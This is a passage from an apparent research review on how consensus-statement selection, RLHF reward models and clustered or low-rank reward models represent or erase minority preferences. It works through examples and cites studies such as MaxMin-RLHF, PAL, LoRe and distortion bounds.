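Some groups need one joint statement instead of a slate, so they can't give each minority a statement of its own. The proportional veto core gives every coalition of voters the power to block statements in proportion to its size. A coalition with 30% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In general, a coalition T can block statement a if there is a set S of statements that all its members prefer to a, and

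share of alternatives in S > 1 − share of voters in T

The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. Chooi and colleagues extend this 1980s idea to the practically unlimited number of statements a language model could write. They replace the share of alternatives in a set S with the chance that the model's next draft belongs to S.

A simple procedure finds a statement close to the core. The platform draws many drafts, then picks people at random, and each in turn removes the draft they like least until only the winner is left. The number of drafts needed doesn't depend on the size of the population, but the proven guarantee requires about 10,800 drafts to tolerate an error of 0.1 in the condition above with a 5% risk of failure. The first person would have to find their least favourite among all of them.

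This rule can protect a crosscutting minority. Suppose a language model drafts 100 statements for the example population, and 15 of them take the majority's side on the third issue. If all 20 minority members like those 15 least, they prefer each of the other 85 to any of them. Since 85% is more than 80%, they can block all 15.

The protection depends on which issue matters more to the minority's members. If they care more about the first issue, on which they are split ten to ten, they will put different statements at the bottom of their rankings and may be unable to block any statement together. Rankings record these priorities, unlike agree-or-disagree votes. Being able to block a statement also doesn't put the minority's own view into the final text.

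### The voting rule in the Habermas Machine

Chooi and colleagues use this idea to criticise how the Habermas Machine chooses a statement. Its language model drafts 16 possible joint statements from the group members' written opinions, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze rule, a voting method, then picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce four winners. The members rank these themselves, and the Schulze rule makes the final choice.

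The Schulze rule is majoritarian. If more than half the members prefer one statement to each of the others, that statement wins, however strongly the rest object. The system's developers found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this finding was an average over the developers' experiments. An average doesn't guarantee anything to the minority in a particular group.

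The disagreement is partly about near-identical drafts. The developers chose the Schulze rule because adding copies of a statement doesn't change the result, so nobody can win by submitting many copies. Chooi and colleagues imagine 99 interchangeable neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting draft, the Schulze rule selects it. Under the proportional veto core, any coalition of more than 1% of voters who prefer the neutral drafts can block it.

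However, counting copies gives power to whoever controls the drafts. If the model in the earlier example had written 25 statements on the majority's side instead of 15, the minority would have only 75 statements that all its members prefer. It could block one of the 25 only if its members also agreed about which of those were worst. The result therefore depends on what the language model tends to write, much as Polis's rankings depend on where the software draws the groups. Chooi and colleagues concede that voters must find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable, and suggest drawing a random voter for each draft and writing it from that person's perspective.

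They tested several rules on simulated populations of 100 voters and 100 statements, with a language model playing all the voters. Each rule used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The test measured how much stricter the blocking condition above would have to be for no coalition to block the chosen statement. A value of 0 means no coalition can block it, and 0.01 means the condition would have to be one percentage point stricter.

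The Schulze rule's average ranged from 0.003 to 0.011 across the six topics, while a veto-based rule stayed below 0.0015. The veto-based rule was designed to do well on this measure, so its lead is unsurprising. The Schulze rule's values are also small, which suggests its lack of a guarantee seldom mattered much in these populations. Choosing the statement with the most first-place votes did worse than choosing at random on every topic.

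Asking a language model to write the common-ground statement directly gave less reliable results. These are the averages for abortion:

| Method | Mixed population | Conservative population |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Language model, given statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Language model, given descriptions of the voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Language model, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
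| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

The language model did well in the mixed population even without information about the voters, but in the conservative population it did worse than a random choice unless it had descriptions of them. The statements a model picks as common ground may therefore suit the general public better than the group actually meeting. No human voters took part, so the table can't show how often this would happen in practice.

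### Generating a whole slate

Generative social choice applies the committee approach to statements that a language model writes for the slate. The model also predicts how much each participant would agree with each statement. Unlike a search for common ground, this method can give a minority a statement that other people reject.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) explains why justified representation alone isn't enough for such a slate. If one statement supports a proposal and another opposes it, the pair can satisfy the rule even when far more people are on one side. Readers may then think opinion is evenly divided. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, assigns every person to a statement and keeps the number of people assigned to each statement proportional to the space it takes up. If 80 people support a proposal and 20 oppose it, the supporters get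 about four fifths of the space.

Balancing alone doesn't get the third issue onto the slate in the example population. If the slate has three statements on the first issue and two on the second, we can assign 20 people to each statement so that 75 of the 100 get one they agree with. Only five of the other 25 support the third issue, which is too few to claim a place on the slate.

Measuring how much people agree can help more. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* applies the fairness rule at every level of agreement. Suppose the 20 minority members rate the third-issue statements 9 out of 10, and the other statements they agree with 6. All 20 would then support a third-issue statement at level 9, but none would support anything on the slate at that level. The slate would fail the rule, and a fair replacement would have to include a statement that at least one of them rates 9 or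 higher.

The minority would get this protection only if the ratings were accurate. Ratings predicted from people's other opinions would probably miss the minority's view, so participants would have to rate statements on the issue themselves, which takes more of their time.

### Do people feel better represented?

In Venkat's randomised trial, people felt better represented by a social-choice summary than by Polis's. The thesis reporting the trial, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, also tested a third method, inspired by argumentation theory (the study of which arguments people can consistently accept together).

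Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* that the statements Polis lists for a group may contradict one another, and so may one person's votes. In a Polis conversation about Canadian elections, 14 people agreed both that the existing system "results in more stable governance" and that proportional representation would reduce wild policy swings. To avoid this, Bernreiter and colleagues select a few complete viewpoints, each a set of statements that don't conflict with one another and can be defended against conflicting statements outside the set. The method requires marking which statements conflict, which they did by hand.

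Their measure of representation also counts only the statements a person approves. The eleven statements in the example population need not conflict, so one viewpoint could contain them all. Everyone who agrees with at least one statement would then count as perfectly represented, although only five people agree with all eleven.

In Venkat's trial, the social-choice summary had a consistent advantage over Polis's, and the random assignment makes it likely that the summaries themselves caused it. This is the most direct evidence that choosing statements as a committee can improve on Polis's clustering in participants' judgment, though the advantage may be small.

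The trial measured whether people felt represented, not whether a reader could learn what they think. A member of the crosscutting minority might be satisfied with a slate that reflects their views on the two larger issues, or might notice that the third is missing. An average over all participants can't distinguish these reactions. A future trial could ask people which issue matters most to them before they see a summary, then compare ratings between those whose issue appears in it and those whose issue doesn't.

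## What happens to minority preferences when a reward model averages everyone?

A reward model gives each answer a single score for everybody, so it can't reserve a place for a minority as a slate can. The comparisons used to train it are usually anonymous, which makes it impossible to cluster people by their views or protect the smaller groups. This approach, called mean aggregation, treats disagreement as noise around one correct score.

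### Fitting one score to pooled choices

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers into the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If 80% of people choose A, the best gap is the one that predicts 80%, which is ln(80/20) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

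The reward gap is the same whether 20 people out of 100 always dissent or all 100 dissent 20% of the time. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that infinitely many populations fit any given set of pooled percentages.

Suppose people in the example population compare answers that differ on only one issue. The majority's answer on the third issue scores 1.39 more than the minority's, while opposing answers on the first or second issue get equal scores. Because the reward model depends only on how many people prefer each answer, these gaps would be the same if all 20 members of the minority agreed on both larger issues instead of being spread across them. A minority that Polis would find easily because its members vote alike therefore has no advantage in the reward model.

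Some developers also discard the percentage of annotators who preferred each response. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as standard to replace several annotators' choices with the majority's choice before training. If 80% of the population prefers A and five randomly chosen people judge each pair, the majority of the five prefers A 94% of the time. A reward model trained on those majority labels would learn a reward gap of 2.79 between A and B, instead of the 1.39 it would learn from individual choices.

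### How training sharpens the split

The reward model's scores then guide the training of a language model, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training raises the average score of the language model's answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. The best solution has a simple form:

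odds of A over B after training = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

When the gap is ln 4, the last factor is 4^(1/β). The table shows how often the language model would give the minority's answer, B, if A and B were the only possible answers.

| β | Neutral starting model | Starting model favours A, 9 to 1 | Starting model favours B, 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 0.7% | 36% |
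| 0.1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 117,000 |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the minority keeps its 20% only if β is 1 and the starting model is neutral. When they generated random pairs of answers with two small language models, the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all the probability. They suggest that differences in length may be the cause, since a longer answer's probability is the product of more word probabilities, so it is usually lower. On evenly divided issues, where the scores are equal, training would leave the starting model's lean in place.

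Without the penalty, the language model would give only the majority's answer, even if people split 51 to 49. Xiao and colleagues call the near-total loss of minority answers "preference collapse". *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single answer to the goal of maximising expected reward, and the penalty counteracts that pressure without removing it.

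Averaging and sharpening remove different information. Averaging removes who disagreed and how strongly, and gentler training wouldn't recover it. The scores still reflect the 80/20 split, but sharpening then removes that split from the answers. Better reward data wouldn't prevent this, because it happens even if the reward model has learned the split perfectly.

Xiao and colleagues address the sharpening by replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, chosen so that the best solution matches the reward model's split. Their first version made one of the two language models produce unreadable text, so they applied the bonus only to answers that the starting model considered reasonably likely. The restricted bonus reduced their measure of the mismatch with the reward model's split from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

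Matching the split isn't obviously fairer. A language model that gives everyone A 80% of the time gives members of the majority their preferred answer 80% of the time and members of the minority theirs 20% of the time, for an average of 68%. Sharpening the model until it always gives A satisfies the majority every time and raises the average to 80%, but members of the minority then never get their preferred answer. Neither model can give B only to the people who want it, because neither has information about who they are.

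### Strength of preference

A comparison also doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one answer to the other. Suppose 60% of people value answer a at 1 and answer b at 0.9, while the other 40% value a at 0 and b at 1. The mean value is 0.60 for a and 0.94 for b. But if everyone always chooses the answer they value more, a wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score.

Mistakes in people's choices can change the result. Suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the scores replaced by their own values multiplied by a number s. The higher s is, the more consistently their choices follow their values.

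| Consistency, s | The 60% choose a | The 40% choose a | a wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 10 | 73% | 0% | 44% |
| 16 | 83% | 0% | 50% |
| 30 | 95% | 0% | 57% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0% | 60% |

At s = 1, people who barely prefer answer a choose almost at random, while those who strongly prefer answer b usually choose it. Answer b wins because how often people choose against their preference depends on how strong that preference is. Once s exceeds about 16, even people with a slight preference choose fairly consistently, and answer a wins. More careful annotators can therefore make the reward model worse at identifying the answer with the higher mean value.

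*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A company trains a chatbot for university applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These high-income customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gets slightly more convenient answers, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford to study.

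Giving more weight to strong preferences can favor the people with the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. Taking the mean also assumes that one person's 0.9 is equivalent to another's, which comparison data can't confirm.

### Borda counting

With more than two answers, a pooled reward model behaves like the Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over its opponents. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model's fitted scores rank answers by Borda count if every pair is equally likely to appear.

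Suppose there is a third answer, c. The 60% rank the answers a, b, c and the 40% rank them b, c, a, with no mistakes.

| Answer | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Now b gets the highest score, although 60% of people like a best. Unlike majority rule, Borda counting here favours an answer that everyone ranks first or second.

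But the minority can't rely on this. The result depends on how often c appears, because b gains its lead by beating c. If developers draw both answers in each comparison at random, a has the highest score when c makes up less than a fifth of the draws, and b does when c makes up more. The top answer changes even though nobody's preferences do, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't help. The number of statements on an issue has a similar effect on a Polis map.

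Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for this problem in 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each response option, then calculated the Borda ranking for different mixes of comparisons. Changing the mix could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, moving 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. These are calculations from survey answers, but they show that ordinary disagreements can produce the effect.

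One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With all options equally common, the Borda count ranked the third of four options first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value. Shirali and colleagues also show that Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the reward model, leads to the same Borda ranking.

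Borda counting also rewards strategic answers. In the table above, the 60% could claim to prefer c to b. Then b would win only 40% of its comparisons and c 50%, leaving a in first place with 60%. An organised majority could defeat a compromise this way, and the reward model could not distinguish the false answers from sincere ones.

### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

A better fitting method can't solve the problem if the data don't contain the answer. Consider two populations that never make mistakes:

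| | 60% of people value a, b at | 40% of people value a, b at | Mean value of a | Mean value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 1, 0.9 | 0, 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Second population | 1, 0 | 0.9, 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

In both cases, answer *a* wins exactly 60% of comparisons. Any method that uses only those percentages must rank the answers the same way in both, so it gets the order of the means wrong in one.

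Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a result of this kind for people who make no mistakes, but the difficulty remains when people make random errors. In the first population, with s = 1, a wins 42% of comparisons and has a lower mean than b. But a would also win 42% if a fifth of people valued it 10 points more than b and everyone else valued it about 0.95 points less, and its mean would then be higher than b's. Shirali and colleagues proved in 2025 that no method can always learn how options rank by average reward from anonymous comparisons, whichever continuous formula links people's values to their choices.

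The proof doesn't cover cases where a developer has a little information about who answered. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer who can link pairs of choices made by the same person can estimate how much people differ, and so approximate the average better.

With more information, the average can be recovered exactly. Suppose there are two equally common types of people, one valuing a 0.1 more than b and the other valuing a 1 less than b. If one person of each type judges this pair with s = 1, both choose a 14.1% of the time and both choose b 34.7% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is 0.41, or e^(0.1 − 1), so its logarithm is the sum of the two differences in value, and half of that sum is the average.

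This method uses only the comparisons on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains a language model directly on comparisons must discard the disagreements to find the right average. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which requires more data and computing.

### Distortion

How much average value can be lost this way? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it with a ratio called distortion:

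distortion = highest mean value achievable / mean value the method achieves

A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that people get half the value they could have had. Gölz and colleagues look for the worst case over all populations whose values lie between 0 and 1, with choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula at consistency s. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

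D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Suppose s = 10 and about 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50–50, because the minority's near-certain choices exactly offset the majority's slight lean the other way. Nothing in the data identifies the special answer, although its mean value is five times that of any other. With many possible answers, a method that relies on this data would almost never pick it.

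A reward model can do worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its worst case lies between D and D².

| Consistency, s | Limit for any method, D | Upper bound for a reward model, D² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

If training also has to keep the language model close to its starting point, a reward model's worst-case loss grows exponentially with s. The loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the language model can give. For example, suppose s = 10 and there are three answers. Nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while 3 people in 10,000 value only b. If almost all comparisons involve c, b scores slightly higher than a, because those few people reliably choose b over c. If the starting model also almost never writes c, training moves it towards b instead of a,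 which favours a tiny minority over nearly everyone else, even though b's mean value is more than 300 times lower than a's.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids that mismatch by skipping the scores and looking for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds D, with or without a limit on how far training can move the model. They make the same criticism of public leaderboards that rank language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes.

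These are worst cases, and many of them depend on implausible populations. Distortion also measures the average over everyone, so a method can do well on it while leaving a minority with nothing.

### Measured effects on minorities

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how pooling preferences affects a minority. They trained a single reward model on the choices of two groups with different preferences, both simulated by GPT-4, and varied the groups' relative sizes. Accuracy is how often the reward model predicted a group's choices in new comparisons.

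| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurred once one group was twice as large as the other. At that ratio and above, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. The majority gained only about 5 percentage points.

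In a second test, 80% of the comparisons favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. A small language model, GPT-2, learned to write positive reviews but not short ones, although a review can be both. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training separate reward models for clusters of users. Their simulated groups were much more uniform than real ones, and the language models are now old, so the table is better evidence of the mechanism than of how large its effect is today.

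Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement among real annotators. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five people judged each pair. They excluded pairs on which people reported only ties or slight preferences. They then read a sample of the disagreements and recorded the causes, often more than one for each.

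| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of this disagreement seems to come from differences in taste or in how people understood the request. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the data and found that the gap between the two answers' scores was about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. This was true even for models trained on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's. A perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model would give divided pairs a smaller gap, so real reward models lose some information about disagreement that the formula could keep.

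Annotators can also disagree because they were given different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both sets of choices.

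Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of the range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A developer can tell from a wide range that an answer divides people, but not who those people are or whether the same people object to other answers.

The newest measurements suggest that replacing the reward model isn't enough to protect minorities. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They converted each person's ratings into one comparison, trained several methods to choose how often to serve each coffee, and calculated distortion separately for six overlapping groups, including the whole population and groups defined by age, gender and expertise. The table shows the average distortion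 for whichever group did worst.

| Method | Worst group's distortion |
|---|---|
| Nash learning, same mix for everyone | 1.28 |
| Their own method, same mix for everyone | 1.25 |
| Each coffee equally often, no training | 1.12 |
| Their own method, using group membership | 1.08 |

Both methods that served everyone the same mix raised the population's average rating but left several groups worse off than they would have been with no training. Neither method uses a reward model, and Nash learning has the best possible guarantee for the population as a whole, so the harm must come from giving everyone the same mix. Brodkey and colleagues chose some of the groups for having tastes that differed from the average, so the gap would probably be smaller for groups picked at random.

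### The case for averaging

Averaging is practical because a developer needs only one comparison from each person and doesn't have to store anyone's identity, guess how many groups exist or decide what to do when they conflict. Learning individual preferences takes many judgments per person, and few datasets have them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that preference datasets that keep each annotator's label are scarce. In PRISM, one of the best-known datasets on differing preferences, no two people rate the same item.

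Averaging also works well when the disagreement is noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank answers by their mean value if people's deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Individual slips, like those in the memory study in the first section, might come close to meeting this condition. It fails when some answers are more divisive than others, as in the Pell Grant example.

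People also disagree less about quality than raw figures suggest. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, averaging 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the study began with six annotators and dropped one for agreeing less with the others. This is a common way to remove careless work, but it would also remove someone with a consistent minority view.

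When people share a standard, averaging can help every group. In a second test, Brodkey and colleagues used a language model to simulate people of different ages, educational backgrounds and tastes rating six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Two of the answers were factually wrong. Nash learning with the same mix for everyone reduced the worst group's distortion from 1.74 with no training to 1.36, because almost nobody preferred the wrong answers.

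A pooled reward model often gets the average right even when people disagree strongly. Shirali and colleagues simulated three equally common types of people, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on their anonymous choices agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of new pairs, compared with 93.9% for a model that used choices from all three types on every pair. The loss was only about 4 percentage points, although the impossibility proof shows that no method can always succeed. The test measured agreement only with the average, not with each type.

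Averaging over many items can also hide disagreements that matter. *Whose Gold?* compared two pools of annotators who disagreed substantially on individual items but produced identical rankings of six language models. The rankings matched partly because the list was short, and similar changes to the labels would reorder a list of ten models with 86% probability. A developer who only wants to know which of a few language models is best can probably ignore who the annotators were, but not one who trains a language model on the individual choices, because training uses the items on which the pools disagree.

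The hardest part of the defence to assess is how much disagreement is noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that classifiers trained on majority labels for hateful and offensive posts were overconfident on contested posts. It hypothesises that the same happens in reward models, but did not test this. It also acknowledges that with three annotators per post, a two-to-one split could reflect a real difference in values or one person misreading the post. To tell these apart, developers would have to ask the same people about the same items more than once and record who gave each answer.

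## Do clustered or low-rank reward models represent crosscutting minorities better?

A single score per answer can't satisfy people who want different answers, so several research groups have trained reward models that give each answer more than one score. Some groups cluster annotators and train a reward model for each cluster. Others model each person's preferences as a combination of shared components, or train a small set of reward models whose preferences differ about as often as people's do. In theory, some of these methods suit a crosscutting minority much better than others, but they have shown little benefit on real data so far.

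### One reward model for each cluster

Chakraborty and colleagues call their method MaxMin-RLHF. Its first stage sorts annotators and trains reward models together:

1. The developer chooses the number of clusters and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The software assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most likely.
3. It retrains each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.
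4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

The second stage trains one language model for everyone. In each round, the software finds the cluster whose reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest average score, then trains the language model to raise that score.

In one test, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 annotators, 30 from each of two groups with different preferences. They set the number of clusters to two, and after four rounds the software had assigned every annotator to the correct group. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's.

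| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF with two clusters | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, first group ten times larger | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The test favoured the method because the number of clusters was right, the groups were the same size, and the simulated members of each group had the same preferences.

The example population is a harder case. Suppose we turn each of its eleven statements into a pair of answers, one agreeing and one disagreeing, and each person picks the answer that matches their vote.

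| Clusters | Division that fits best | Choices predicted correctly | Minority members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 55% | 20 of 100 |
| 2 | First issue | 83% | 10 of 50 in each cluster |
| 4 | First and second issues | 96% | 5 of 25 in each cluster |
| 8 | All three issues | 100% | Four clusters of 5 |

With two clusters, both reward models score the majority's answer on the third issue 1.39 higher than the minority's, the same gap a pooled reward model would give. Training therefore favours the majority's answer whichever cluster is worse off, so helping the worse-off cluster does not help the minority. The minority has reward models of its own only with eight clusters. If every preferred answer counts equally, the language model would then give both answers on the third issue equally often, although four fifths of the population prefer one of them.

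The clusters also depend on the initial reward models. If the two initial models differed only on the third issue, the software would put all 20 minority members in one cluster and everyone else in the other, and further rounds would change nothing. But that division predicts only 59% of choices, so a developer who tried several pairs of initial models and kept the best fit would discard it.

Identifying the worst-off cluster is also partly arbitrary. Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score from one cluster's reward model would not change how well it fits that cluster's choices, but could change which cluster has the lowest average score.

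### Prototypes and shared components

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) lets people fall between groups. One version represents answers as points, gives each person an ideal point, and predicts that they will choose whichever answer is closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts the prototypes, each person's weights and the positions of the answers together.

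Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, mix scores instead of ideal points. Their reward model gives each answer B scores, one for each shared component, and combines them with personal weights:

reward for person i = wᵢ₁ × R₁ + wᵢ₂ × R₂ + … + wᵢB × RB

Suppose a short reply about treating a burn scores 2 on the first component and 0 on the second, while a long reply scores 0 and 3. For someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the short reply gets a reward of 1.6 and the long one gets 0.6. For someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.6 and 2.1, so the model predicts that the first person will choose the short reply and the second will choose the long one.

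Both methods produce low-rank models, in which each person's preferences are a weighted mix of a few shared components. To add a person, the developer keeps the components fixed and learns only that person's weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than training another reward model.

### How many clusters or components does it take?

If people hold views on d independent yes-or-no issues, a clustered model needs a separate cluster for each of the 2^d possible combinations. A low-rank model can use one component per issue, with a positive weight for people on one side and a negative weight for people on the other.

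LoRe and PAL don't allow negative weights, so a person can ignore a component but not reverse it. A low-rank model with this restriction needs at least d + 1 components to cover every combination. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) removes the restriction so that some people can penalise what others reward.

| Independent issues | Clusters | Components, negative weights allowed | Components, no negative weights |
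|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 11 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 13 | 14 |

Low-rank models therefore represent crosscutting views much better, provided they have enough components. In the example population, three components can fit all 100 people if negative weights are allowed. Without negative weights, they can fit at most seven of the eight combinations of views, and the smallest loss comes from leaving out a combination held by five minority members. Two components can fit at most six combinations, even with negative weights.

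Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested a low-rank model on preferences that cut across one another. They defined 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and created users who independently liked or disliked each one, which allows 8,192 kinds of user. The model had to learn its components from the users' choices, without access to the 13 features.

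When the model learned 32 components, it predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 new users after only ten comparisons from each, and its accuracy hardly fell as users' tastes became more varied. Thirty-two is more than twice the number of features behind the choices, so a model may need more components in practice than the table suggests.

An ordinary pooled reward model still performed worse than the low-rank model when Barreto and colleagues refitted its final layer for each new user. Its internal features were learned without data on who made each choice, and they apparently didn't capture how people differed. A developer who wants to represent a crosscutting minority probably has to track which annotator made each choice from the start.

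### Matching the share who prefer each answer

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues train a small set of reward models and give each a weight, without needing a record of who made each choice. For any two answers A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher should equal the share of people who prefer A.

The developer trains the first model on the observed shares and each later model on the remaining error, recalculating the weights every time. The developer stops adding models after a fixed number, or when the error on new pairs stops falling.

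In theory, a small set of reward models can approximate the share of a population that prefers one option to another. If k people drawn at random each supply one model, and a share p of the population prefers option A, the squared difference between p and the share of models that prefer A averages p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 models must therefore have a squared error of 0.01 or less, averaged across comparisons, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

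Halpern and colleagues trained eight models on each of four datasets. In many cases, two to four models matched the shares of people preferring each answer better than any single reward model whose output is always counted as a vote for the majority's answer. This is an easy baseline to beat, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also express an 80/20 split through the gap between its scores for the two answers.

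For the example population, three reward models would match every share exactly:

| Weight | First issue | Second issue | Third issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Disagree | Disagree | Majority's view |
| 30% | Agree | Agree | Majority's view |
| 20% | Agree | Agree | Minority's view |

The minority's view keeps its 20% share however its members divide on the larger issues, which isn't possible with two or four clusters. But the third model matches only five of the 20 members on every issue. If each reward model were used to train a separate language model, the other 15 would have to choose between one that reflects their view on the third issue and one that fits them better on the larger issues.

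They also show that developers can remove models that disagree with people unusually often without losing much accuracy. This would not remove the minority's model here, because the cut-off is at least twice the best possible model's rate of disagreement. The best possible model disagrees with a randomly chosen person on 45% of the eleven pairs, and the minority's model disagrees on 55%.

### What the developer has to know

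None of these methods needs annotators' age, gender or politics, but all except pairwise calibration need to link the choices that each person made.

| Method | Information about annotators | What the developer sets |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which choices came from the same person | Number of clusters |
| PAL | Which choices came from the same person | Number of prototypes |
| LoRe | Which choices came from the same person | Number of components |
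| Pairwise calibration | Share of several people who prefer each answer | Number of reward models, or a stopping rule |

PRISM and Community Alignment are public datasets that record which choices came from the same person. PRISM contains choices that 1,500 people from 75 countries made during live conversations with 21 language models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected Community Alignment in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025).

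| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

A dataset can also miss a minority's preferences because the candidate replies are too alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone telling a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the data can't show who wanted the religious one, just as Polis can't show support for a view that nobody has put into a statement.

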